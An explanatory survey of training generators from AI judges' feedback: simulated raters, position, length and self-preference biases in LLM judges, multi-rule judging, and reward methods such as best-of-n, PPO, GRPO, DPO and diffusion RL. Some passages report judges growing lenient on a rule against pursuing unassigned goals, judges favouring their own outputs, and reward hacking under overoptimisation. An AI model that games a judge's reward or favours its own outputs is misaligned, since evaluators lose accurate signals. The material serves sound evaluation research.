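Constitutional AI and RLAIF used language models to get good labels. For their AlpacaFarm simulator, Dubois and colleagues wanted realistic ones.

A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, about as often as another crowdworker did (66%). But GPT-4's verdicts varied far too little to mimic crowdworkers' verdicts. GPT-4 differed from its own majority only 10% of the time, while a crowdworker differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time.

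The researchers therefore built a pool of 13 simulated raters. Five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used an older OpenAI model, Davinci003. Their prompts contained different examples and formats, and the researchers instructed one GPT-4 rater to favour long answers and another to favour short ones. For training data, they also flipped a random 25% of the verdicts. This has the same effect as replacing half of the verdicts with coin tosses, so they had to pay for only half of the labels. The disagreement rate was 26% without the flips and 43% with them, and the human rate was between the two.

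A thousand comparisons cost $300 from crowdworkers and $12 from the simulated pool, and the coin tosses cut the pool's cost to $6. The paper reports a 45-fold saving in its introduction and a 50-fold saving elsewhere. The pool also had similar biases to people. Crowdworkers chose the longer answer 62% of the time and simulated raters 64%. Crowdworkers chose answers containing lists 69% of the time and simulated raters 63%.

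To test the simulator, the researchers trained versions of LLaMA 7B, a small open model, on simulated comparisons and had the simulated raters judge the results. They then repeated the process with human comparisons and human judges. Each system's score is the share of 805 instructions on which raters preferred its answer to Davinci003's.

| Method | Simulated win rate (%) | Human win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
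| PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Fine-tuning on best-of-n outputs | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Imitating 52,000 example answers | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| Imitating 10,000 example answers | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Imitating the preferred answer in each pair | 36.6 | 37.9 |

The simulated and human rankings had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical order. That figure includes existing models such as GPT-4, which are easy to rank. For the six systems in the table, the correlation was 0.94, and only the two versions trained on example answers swapped places. This is a good result, but with so few systems, a second swap would have lowered the correlation noticeably.

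The added noise was essential for reproducing the overoptimisation seen with human labels. With the single GPT-4 rater, win rates never fell, which would have misled a researcher about when to stop. Most of this difference came from flipping verdicts rather than from using a variety of raters, and 25% was the lowest flip rate tested that produced overoptimisation.

But realistic labels were worse for training a generator meant for actual use. When people judged the generators, the one trained with PPO on noisy simulated labels won 43% of the time, about the same as its 44% before that training. Training on the single GPT-4 rater gave 50%, and training on human comparisons gave 55%. A developer who wants a better generator should therefore use the most accurate and consistent judge available, even though it imitates a group of human raters poorly.

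### Order, length and authorship

LLM judges can prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on human-labelled pairs of chatbot answers, showing each pair in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose each position half of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, while Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69% of the time. Qwen was also highly consistent when given the same prompt again, so repeating a prompt doesn't reveal this bias.

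Other studies count how often swapping the answers changes the verdict. The results vary widely:

- *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama 3 8B.
- *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports rates from 24% for GPT-OSS-120B to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.
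- Lukassen and colleagues found that five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly ever changed their verdicts.

Newer models explain some of this, but the material being judged matters too. In Norman and colleagues' test on chatbot answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4 percentage points from neutral. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, it chose the second position in both orders 794 times and the first position in both orders only once. Order probably matters most when the judge can't tell which answer is better. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), the four judges matched the reference answer on 60–69% of pairs where the order made no difference, but on only 47–51% of pairs where it did, about the same as chance.

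Some changes in a judge's verdicts are random. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two judges were run repeatedly at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness. One judge's verdicts still varied between runs on about 21% of items, and the other's on about 7.5%. Lukassen and colleagues therefore send each original prompt twice and subtract the changes that occur even when the prompt is the same.

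The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge to compare the responses in both orders and average the results, which doubles the number of judgments. Averaging turns a biased verdict into something close to a tie, but doesn't find the right answer. On JudgeBench, Qian and colleagues report that Llama 3.3 70B was right 63% of the time overall but right in both orders on only 47% of pairs.

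Evidence on whether judges favor longer answers is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict, below 0.011 for all 21 judges, but they used ordinary answers and a single prompt. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested judges on deliberately expanded answers. Three judges preferred the longer version (+0.24 to +0.44), Claude preferred the shorter one (−0.12), and GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04). Developers therefore have to test the judge they plan to use.

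A judge's preference for its own outputs is harder to measure, since a strong model may rate its own answers highly because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a separate quality score from the judge's score to correct for this. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours one from an equally capable model. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used a task with no correct answer and found that the preference disappeared when judges didn't know who had made each choice. A choice scored higher when labelled as the judge's own and lower when labelled as another's, even if the label was false. If that holds for other tasks, hiding the source would remove much of the problem. Judges may also favour models from the same company or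 family, a concern that *Who Judges Matters* (2026) traces through several recent studies.

### Long lists of rules

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, AI feedback began with pairwise preferences and later expanded to rubrics. With a rubric, the judge decides whether the output meets each criterion, and each criterion has a weight, which is negative for faults. The reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria that the output meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights. For example, a medical answer might earn 5 points for advising a visit to a doctor, 3 for naming a side effect and −2 for giving a wrong dose. An answer that advises the visit, names no side effect and gives a wrong dose would receive $(5-2)/8 = 0.375$. Some developers use certain criteria as vetoes instead of weighting them.

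Checking all the criteria in one call takes much less compute than checking them separately, but it can change the verdicts. In the Princeton study *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (November 2026), Liao, Nadeem and colleagues tested this with 57 rules adapted from the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour. Six judges assessed 500 conversations against each rule alone and against the full list, and the researchers repeated every call five times.

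In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violations when given all 57 rules.

Verdicts changed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge, and almost always became more lenient. Many of the largest changes were on rules about style, such as being concise. But all six judges also became more lenient on a rule meant to be absolute, which forbids the model from pursuing goals other than those it was given. The judges added up their verdicts correctly within a single call, so the changes came from interpreting individual rules differently.

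The researchers also counted a conversation as inconsistent when the verdict on a whole list of rules didn't match the separate verdicts on each rule. This happened in roughly 10–30% of conversations when the list had two rules and 40–80% when it had all 57. Part of that increase would occur even if context made no difference, because one violation is enough to fail the whole list. If a judge wrongly reported a violation in 1% of separate checks, 57 checks would produce at least one false alarm 44% of the time. The comparisons of individual rules don't have this problem.

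The stricter verdict isn't necessarily right either, since there was no human answer key. In another example from Liao and colleagues, a chatbot told a slightly drunk passenger to take over from a much drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B judged that this might encourage illegal behaviour when it checked only the rule against doing so, but that it encouraged safe behaviour when it had the full list of rules.

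Requiring a verdict on every rule before the overall one made three judges more consistent and two less so. Training worked better. Rewarding one judge, Gemma-4-31B, for overall verdicts that matched its separate verdicts on the rules cut its inconsistency from 71% to 38% on new conversations. Rewriting the rules also helped, and both of the best rewritten lists stated which rules take priority. The study didn't test whether a more consistent judge trains a better generator.

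### Better judgements and better training

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (September 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues investigated that link for rubric-based judges. They trained two small generators on medical and scientific questions, with either a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. They varied whether the judge gave a yes/no verdict or a score from 0 to 10 on each criterion, whether it explained itself before the verdict, after it or not at all, and whether it checked the criteria separately or together. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the trained generators on four test sets, which gave 16 comparisons for each choice.

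The training algorithm compares eight responses to the same question and learns from the differences in their rewards, so it learns nothing when all eight rewards are equal. The researchers measured the tie rate, which is the share of response pairs with identical rewards, and the uniformity rate, which is the share of groups in which all eight rewards are equal. For example, if six responses score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs (54%) are tied, but the group isn't uniform.

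Compared with yes/no verdicts, scores from 0 to 10 reduced ties in all eight combinations of generator, judge and subject. They also produced the better generator in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of eight with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, even though that judge's measured accuracy fell in all four of its settings. The accuracies of scores and verdicts aren't fully comparable, because a score that is off by one point gets 90% credit while a wrong verdict gets none. Most of the generators' gains were small. The largest was from 0.557 to 0.589, and several others were within the variation between repeated runs.

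In 12 of 16 comparisons, the best generator was trained with a judge that gave its verdict before its explanation, although judges usually reason first. The researchers suggest that a weak judge's faulty explanation can lead it to the wrong verdict. Fewer ties can't explain the result, because on medical questions with the Qwen judge, giving the verdict first produced more ties for both generators than explaining first, yet both generators had higher test scores. In one run without explanations, the rewards were identical within 39% of groups, compared with 6% when the judge explained first, and the generator still did about equally well.

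Checking all the criteria together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and produced the better generator in only 6 of 16 comparisons. It also made the Qwen judge return "yes" more often, especially for criteria early or in the middle of the list. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. With a larger, 7-billion-parameter generator, checking criteria together did better on two test sets and worse on the other two, so this method, which takes less compute, may sometimes be good enough.

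Language models, not people, supplied the verdicts treated as correct in these measurements, and one of the three models used also graded the finished generators. The experiments therefore show that a judge's agreement with stronger models doesn't reliably predict its value in training, but they don't show which judge would produce the generator that people like best. Developers who can afford some human ratings can send the hardest cases to people and leave the rest to the judge.

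## Fine-tuning on the judge's scores alone

Developers can use a learned judge as a black box, submitting a prompt and an output and getting back a score without access to the judge's weights. Several methods use these scores to improve outputs, and the simplest leaves the generator unchanged.

### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, the generator produces $n$ outputs for a prompt and the developer keeps the one the judge scores highest. One more output from the same generator has a 1 in $n+1$ chance of outscoring all of them. The selected output therefore scores higher than the new one with probability $n/(n+1)$, assuming no ties.

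The standard formula for the KL divergence comes from ranks. Let $u$ be the share of the reference model's outputs that score below a given output. For a random output, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, its density is $nu^{n-1}$, and the average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n+(n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right)=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

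| $n$ | KL divergence by the formula (nats) | Win rate against a single output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 99.9% |

Many papers, including Gao and colleagues' study of overoptimisation, treat this formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is only an upper bound. For example, if a model has just two possible outputs and gives them equally often, best-of-n can at most make the better one certain, a divergence of $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 5.9 at $n=1{,}000$. The formula is accurate when $n^2$ times the probability of the most likely output is far below 1, which is usually true of long answers but not of one-word answers.

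Most of the gain comes from the first few outputs, and each further improvement requires generating many more. Choosing among 1,000 outputs takes 1,000 times as much generation for every request. Developers can instead do this extra generation once, by fine-tuning the generator on the selected outputs, as Meta did with Llama 2.

### Reward minus drift

Other methods change the generator's weights so that a single output is enough. Most have the same objective, which is the average reward minus a charge for drift:

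$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho).$$

As before, $\pi$ is the generator, $\rho$ is the reference model and $\beta$ is the price of a nat. The best possible generator under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

It takes the reference model's probability for each output, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, rearrange the formula to get $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\rho)+\beta\log Z$. Substituting that for the reward in the objective gives

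$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the generator, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $\pi=\pi^*$.

Suppose a prompt has two possible outputs. The reference model gives the worse one 90% of the time and the better one 10% of the time, their rewards are 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The weights are $0.9\times e^0=0.9$ and $0.1\times e^2=0.74$, so the better output's probability rises from 0.10 to $0.74/1.64$, or about 0.45. The generator's KL divergence from the reference model is then 0.41 nats, and the objective is $0.45-0.5\times0.41=0.25$. Leaving the generator unchanged would give 0.10. Always giving the better output would give a reward of 1 but a drift penalty of 1.15, for a total of −0.15. The result depends heavily on $\beta$. The optimal probability of the better output is 23% if $\beta$ is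 1 and more than 99.9% if $\beta$ is 0.1.

Adding 5 to every score for one prompt changes $Z(x)$ but not the optimal generator. It therefore doesn't matter for this objective that a reward model's scores aren't comparable between prompts.

In practice, nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for text, because it is a sum over every possible output. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes how to approximate the optimum without training. The method draws $n$ outputs from the reference model and picks one at random, with weights proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. The remaining divergence from the optimum shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. The alternative is to train the generator toward the optimum.

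### PPO and GRPO

Training needs to know which way to change the weights, and reinforcement learning can work this out from scores alone. The gradient of the average reward is

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\bigr].$$

The only derivative on the right-hand side is that of the generator's log probability. The judge's score multiplies this derivative, so outputs with high scores become more likely. To reduce noise, algorithms usually replace the score with the advantage, which is how much better the output scored than expected.

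OpenAI trained InstructGPT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced. In PPO, a second network, the value network, predicts the expected reward. Because the algorithm makes several updates from each batch of outputs, it also has to stop the generator from moving too far on old data. Let $w$ be the probability of a token under the current generator divided by its probability when the batch was generated, and let $A$ be the advantage. PPO maximises the average of

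$$\min\bigl(wA,\ \mathrm{clip}(w,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\bigr).$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and the advantage is positive, this expression stops growing once the token is 20% more likely than before, so raising its probability further on that batch gains nothing. Clipping limits the change in each round of updates, while the KL penalty limits the total distance from the reference model.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, drops the value network and compares outputs for the same prompt with each other. This leaves two copies of the language model in memory instead of three, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but GRPO usually needs many more outputs per prompt. With a group of four, it works like this:

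1. The generator writes four responses to one prompt, and the judge scores them 1, 2, 2 and 5.
2. The algorithm calculates the mean, 2.5, and the standard deviation, 1.5.
3. It subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of −1.00, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67.
4. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage. An update with PPO's clipped objective then makes the last response more likely and the others less likely.

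*Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, explains that GRPO also puts the KL penalty directly in the training loss, while PPO usually subtracts it from the reward.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, scores of 2.0, 2.1, 2.1 and 2.4 produce the same advantages as 1, 2, 2 and 5. If the judge's scores differ only because of noise, GRPO amplifies that noise to the same scale as real differences in quality. Groups with equal scores have zero advantages and are no use for training, so *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) collects outputs with nonzero advantages until there are enough for a full batch.

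### DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the rearranged formula for the optimum, $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\rho)+\beta\log Z$. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the term with $Z$, which nobody can compute, cancels out. If people preferred output $a$ to output $b$, the loss is

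$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\rho(a\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(b\mid x)}{\rho(b\mid x)}\right).$$

This is the usual loss for a reward model, except that an output's score is now $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of its probability under the generator to its probability under the reference model. Suppose training has doubled the probability of $a$ and halved that of $b$, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The difference in scores is $0.5\times(\log2+\log2)=0.69$, which corresponds to a probability of 2 in 3 that a person would choose $a$. Pairs that the generator ranks wrongly have the most influence on the next update. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the generator could degenerate.

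In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO. It matched or beat PPO at summarising and answering single questions, and was much simpler to run.

Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so it can't learn from the outputs that the generator writes during training. A reward model can score those outputs, including responses to prompts that nobody has labelled. As the generator changes, its outputs look less like the ones in the fixed pairs. An LLM judge can label new pairs between rounds, but then the developer depends on a learned judge again. DPO also ignores how much better one output is than the other, because each pair records only which was better.

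### Denoising steps as actions

Diffusion models add a difficulty because finding the probability of a finished image would require adding up the probabilities of every chain of noisy images that could have led to it. A language model calculates the probability of each token as it generates an answer, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer.

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* solved this in 2023 by using the probability of each denoising step. Its method, DDPO, relies on the fact that each step draws the next image $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian distribution with a mean $\mu$ that the network predicts. The log probability of a step is therefore

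$$\log\pi(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=-\frac{\lVert x_{t-1}-\mu(x_t,c)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+\text{constant},$$

where $c$ is the prompt and $\sigma_t$ is the amount of noise added at that step. If an image scores well, training moves every predicted mean along its chain toward the point where the random noise happened to take it.

The researchers trained Stable Diffusion on several rewards, including the size of the image as a JPEG file. DDPO reached higher rewards than reward-weighted regression, which fine-tunes the generator on its own images, weighted by their scores. In another experiment, the vision-language model LLaVA described each image, and the reward was the similarity between its description and the prompt. The original generator never succeeded with some prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike", so it could improve on these only through what it learned from other prompts. Nearly all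 the images also became more like cartoons, although the reward didn't explicitly encourage this.

*DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) used the same idea with ImageReward as the judge and added a KL penalty. The divergence between finished images is as hard to compute as their probabilities, but it can't exceed the sum of the average divergences at each step, so *DPOK* penalised that sum instead. Training on 183 prompts raised the average ImageReward score from 0.13 to 0.58 and left the LAION aesthetic score about the same (5.31 before and 5.35 after).

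The researchers also compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on a fixed set of 20,000 images from the original generator, weighted by reward. Eight people judged the results for four prompts and preferred those from reinforcement learning for both image quality and agreement with the prompt. Fine-tuning on the fixed set often produced oversaturated images. One likely reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning scores new images as the generator changes, so it can correct mistakes that weren't in the original set. But they trained a separate model for each prompt, which is a much easier task than improving a general-purpose generator.

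### Adding noise to flow matching models

Many newer image generators are flow matching models, which normally have no random steps. Training usually mixes a clean image $x_0$ with noise $\varepsilon$ to get $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\varepsilon$, and the network learns to predict the velocity $v=\varepsilon-x_0$. To generate an image, the sampler starts with pure noise at $t=1$ and follows the predicted velocity back to $t=0$. The same starting noise always leads to the same image, so the steps have no useful probabilities for reinforcement learning to change.

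Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, made each step random without changing the overall distribution of images. Their sampler follows the equation

$$dx_t=\left[v+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\bigl(x_t+(1-t)v\bigr)\right]dt+\sigma_t\,dw,$$

where $dw$ is fresh random noise. The expression $x_t+(1-t)v$ is the network's estimate of the noise $\varepsilon$ already in the image. Since $t$ runs backwards, the extra term removes some of that noise to make room for the new noise. Each step is then a draw from a Gaussian distribution, as in DDPO, and the researchers could apply GRPO to groups of images for the same prompt.

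One study found that training works with low-quality images as long as the differences between them are informative. Generating the training images in 10 steps instead of the usual 40 made training more than four times as fast and didn't lower the final reward. The finished generator still used 40 steps.

This method raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which has about 2.5 billion parameters, from 63% to 95%. It also raised the model's accuracy at writing requested text in images from 59% to 92%. Versions of DPO and reward-weighted regression did much worse, even when they used new images during training. Without the KL penalty, the GenEval score was the same, but a separate measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77.

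The 95% overstates the generator's general ability, because its training prompts and scores were produced in the same way as the test. Results on less familiar tasks were good but lower. A generator trained to draw two to four objects drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. On T2I-CompBench++, a different benchmark, the score for positioning objects rose from 0.29 to 0.54, but the score for colours rose only from 0.80 to 0.84 and the score for textures fell slightly.

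Flow-GRPO gives every step the same advantage, although the steps do different things. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, argue that this is a cause of reward hacking. Early steps are mostly noise and have little connection to the final score, while late steps can only change small details. Their method uses the judge's score only in the middle steps. They report that this improved quality by an average of 26.7% and sped up training by 36.7%. Treating each step as an action is still common, though, and *Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) starts from this formulation.

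### Training on finished images

*DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses only the finished images and their scores, not the probabilities of the sampling steps. As in pretraining, it adds noise to each image and trains the network to predict the velocity, but the score determines whether the network learns to imitate the image or avoid it.

The method first converts each score to a number $q$ between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an image that is average for its prompt. If $v$ is the correct velocity for the image, $v_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction of the generator that produced it and $v_\theta$ is the current prediction, the simplest version of the loss is

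$$q\,\lVert v_\theta-v\rVert^2+(1-q)\,\lVert(2v_{\text{old}}-v_\theta)-v\rVert^2.$$

The second term contains the mirror image of the current prediction, reflected through the old one. Pulling the mirror image toward a bad output pushes the actual prediction away from it. For a single image, the loss is lowest at

$$v_\theta=v_{\text{old}}+(2q-1)(v-v_{\text{old}}).$$

An average image therefore leaves the generator unchanged, while the best possible image pulls the generator fully toward it and the worst pushes it away equally strongly. When the researchers removed the second term and trained only on good images, rewards collapsed almost immediately.

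In direct comparisons on four rewards, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as fast as Flow-GRPO. On GenEval it reached 98% within about 1,000 steps, while Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 to reach 95%. Zheng and colleagues describe DiffusionNFT's result as a rise from 24%, which is the original generator's score without classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that strengthens the influence of the prompt but requires running the network twice per step. With guidance, the original generator scores 63%. The trained generator no longer needs guidance, which is still useful because each image takes less computation.

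The researchers then trained one generator on five rewards. Compared with the original generator with guidance, its GenEval score rose from 63% to 94%, its text accuracy from 59% to 91% and its PickScore from 22.3 to 23.8. Scores from judges that weren't used in training also rose, including ImageReward from 0.85 to 1.49. These gains are encouraging, but they aren't independent evidence of better images, because those judges learned from human preferences similar to the ones used in training. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends the method to generators that predict an average velocity over a longer interval.

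### Comparing two nearby images

Methods that treat steps as actions also produce very noisy updates. In Flow-GRPO, an image might score well because of a lucky change in one step, but training reinforces the random noise from all of its steps. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues estimated in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (March 2026) that close to half of the individual updates may lower the reward. The useless parts of the updates partly cancel out, but they slow training and let the style of the images drift.

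Their method generates two images from the same starting noise and adds a little randomness along the way, so that the images share a layout but differ in details. If $\Delta x$ is the difference between the images and $\Delta R$ is the difference between their scores, training bends the velocity at every step in the direction

$$\frac{\Delta R}{\lVert\Delta x\rVert^2}\,\Delta x.$$

This vector always points from the worse image toward the better one. For small differences, it estimates the reward gradient's component along $\Delta x$ from two scores, without derivatives.

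McAllister and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a reward that combined PickScore and a vision-language model's answer when asked whether the image matched its caption. Their method reached the same reward as Flow-GRPO 19 times as fast when both used 40 steps, and 5 times as fast when Flow-GRPO used 10. The table gives results on OneIG-Bench, a separate test of how well images match their prompts.

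| Version | Score after 200 epochs | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 71.06 | 79.56 |
| Flow-GRPO with the new sampler | 76.74 | 82.94 |
| Full finite-difference method | 82.13 | 84.25 |
| Full method, with the judge's true gradient | 81.47 | 83.73 |
| Judge's gradient passed back through the sampler | 66.69 | 68.78 |

About half of the early gain, and most of the gain in the highest score, came from a better way of adding noise, which Flow-GRPO could also use. The comparison also left out the KL penalty that Flow-GRPO normally uses, so it may exaggerate Flow-GRPO's problems, such as the grid-like patterns in its images late in training. At equal rewards, the two methods lost diversity about equally fast.

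More surprisingly, using the judge's true gradient instead of an estimate from two scores didn't help (fourth row of the table), so the scores alone were enough for this generator and these judges.

The two newer methods' speed-ups are both measured against Flow-GRPO, but they don't show which method is faster, because the experiments used different rewards. Zheng and colleagues' largest speed-up comes from GenEval, whose rule-based scoring is very different from a human preference score.

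### When scores are the only option

Text generators have to learn from scores because their outputs are discrete. A small change in the weights might raise a token's probability from 30% to 31%, but the sampled token either stays the same or becomes a different one, with nothing in between. The judge's gradient therefore can't pass through the sampling step to the generator's weights. The same is true of image generators that build a picture from discrete tokens.

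Image and video generators with continuous outputs can use the judge's gradients only if the judge is differentiable. Many useful rewards aren't, such as GenEval, which counts the objects that a detector finds, and the reward for rendered text, which counts wrong letters. LLaVA is a neural network, but its descriptions consist of discrete words, which gradients can't pass through. A commercial LLM judge may be differentiable in principle, but its owner returns only the verdict.

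The finite-difference method needs only a preference between two images, so McAllister and colleagues also tried it without a learned judge. One of them compared 3,200 pairs of images over about four hours, and they trained the generator on these choices in 50 rounds. They published example images from this run but no measurements of quality, so it shows that live human feedback is practical on this scale but doesn't show that it works as well as a judge.

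## Sending reward gradients through a diffusion model's sampler

When the judge is a neural network and the developer has its weights, one backward pass through the judge computes how each pixel affects the score. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, and the reward gradient has an entry for each. If the entry for one pixel's red value is 0.002, a small increase in that value raises the score by 0.002 times the increase. A developer with access only to scores would have to change each value in turn and score 786,432 altered images to get the same information.

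The gradient describes only how small changes to the current image would affect the judge's score, and it reflects whatever affects that score, including the judge's errors. But it contains far more information than the score alone, and in 2023 several groups worked out how to pass it back to the generator's weights.

### From the judge to the weights

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* calls its method DRaFT, for direct reward fine-tuning. It maximises the average score of finished images:

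$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{c,\,x_T}\bigl[r(\mathrm{sample}(\theta,c,x_T),\,c)\bigr].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the generator's weights, $c$ for the prompt, $x_T$ for the starting noise and "sample" for the whole chain of denoising steps. DDPO maximises the same kind of average, but it uses the probabilities of random denoising steps. DRaFT normally uses DDIM, a sampler that adds no noise after the start. With the prompt and starting noise fixed, the image then depends only on the weights, so the chain rule gives its derivative.

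The calculation runs backwards from the score:

1. The judge's backward pass gives the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel.
2. Stable Diffusion denoises a compressed form of the image, called a latent, and a decoder network turns the final latent $x_0$ into pixels. A backward pass through the decoder gives the derivative with respect to $x_0$.
3. Each denoising step computes $x_{t-1}$ from $x_t$ and the weights. Its backward pass shows how to change the weights to improve $x_{t-1}$, and also how $x_t$ should have been different. The derivative for $x_t$ then goes back to the step that produced it.
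4. All the steps share the same weights, so their contributions add up.

In symbols, the gradient for one image is

$$\nabla_\theta r=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\left(\prod_{s=1}^{t-1}\frac{\partial x_{s-1}}{\partial x_s}\right)\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial\theta}.$$

The last factor is the direct effect of the weights on one step, and the product carries that effect through the remaining steps to the finished latent. Training moves the weights in the direction that raises the score, $\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta r$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The paper's listing has a minus sign, which would lower the score. The judge and the decoder stay fixed.

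$J$ has no term that keeps the generator close to the reference model. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) warn in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* that a generator trained on reward alone may move too far from the reference model.

### Fitting 50 steps into memory

A backward pass needs the network's intermediate results, or activations, from the forward pass, so a 50-step chain has to store 50 sets of them. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* that Stable Diffusion would need about 1 terabyte for this, more than ten times the memory of a large GPU at the time. Their method, AlignProp, reduced this to about 15 gigabytes with two techniques that DRaFT also uses.

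Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the number of weights that training changes. The original weights $W_0$ of a layer stay frozen, and the developer adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$h=W_0x+BAx.$$

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. With an inner dimension of 8, the matrices $A$ and $B$ have 8,000 weights each, so training computes and stores updates for only 16,000. Adapters cut AlignProp's memory use to about 500 gigabytes.

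The adapters also let the developer adjust the result after training. Multiplying $BA$ by 0.5 moves the weights halfway back to the original generator's, and adding two adapters trained with different judges combines their styles. In the DRaFT paper, adding adapters trained with PickScore and HPSv2 produced images that were more detailed and more saturated than the original generator's.

Gradient checkpointing provided most of the remaining memory saving. The computer stores only the latent at the start of each denoising step and discards the activations. During the backward pass, it reruns one step at a time to recreate them. This requires an extra forward pass for every step, but the computer holds only one step's activations at a time. Prabhudesai and colleagues also tried an invertible sampler, which can recover earlier latents from later ones. It took twice as long as checkpointing and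 led to lower scores.

### Why long chains fail

Even when the whole chain fits in memory, its gradient may be too large or too small to be useful. Suppose each latent is a single number and each step multiplies any small change by 1.1. Over 50 steps, the change grows by a factor of $1.1^{50}$, or about 117. With a factor of 0.9 per step, it would shrink to about 0.005 of its original size.

Besides making the gradient large, this growth can concentrate it in the early sampling steps. If the weights had the same direct effect at every step, growth by a factor of 1.1 per step would mean that the first 25 steps supplied 92% of the total gradient and the last ten only 1.4%. Training would then ignore almost all of the judge's feedback on the final steps.

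*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* reports that the gradient in Stable Diffusion grew rapidly as the backward pass covered more sampling steps. Beyond 30 steps, it was also nearly perpendicular to the gradient from the last step alone, so the two would change the weights in almost unrelated ways.

The usual remedy for exploding gradients is clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a set limit. A very strict limit of 0.001 greatly improved training through all 50 steps, but training through fewer steps still worked better. This makes sense because clipping doesn't change the gradient's direction. When training went through only the last step, limits from 0.001 to 1,000 gave nearly identical results.

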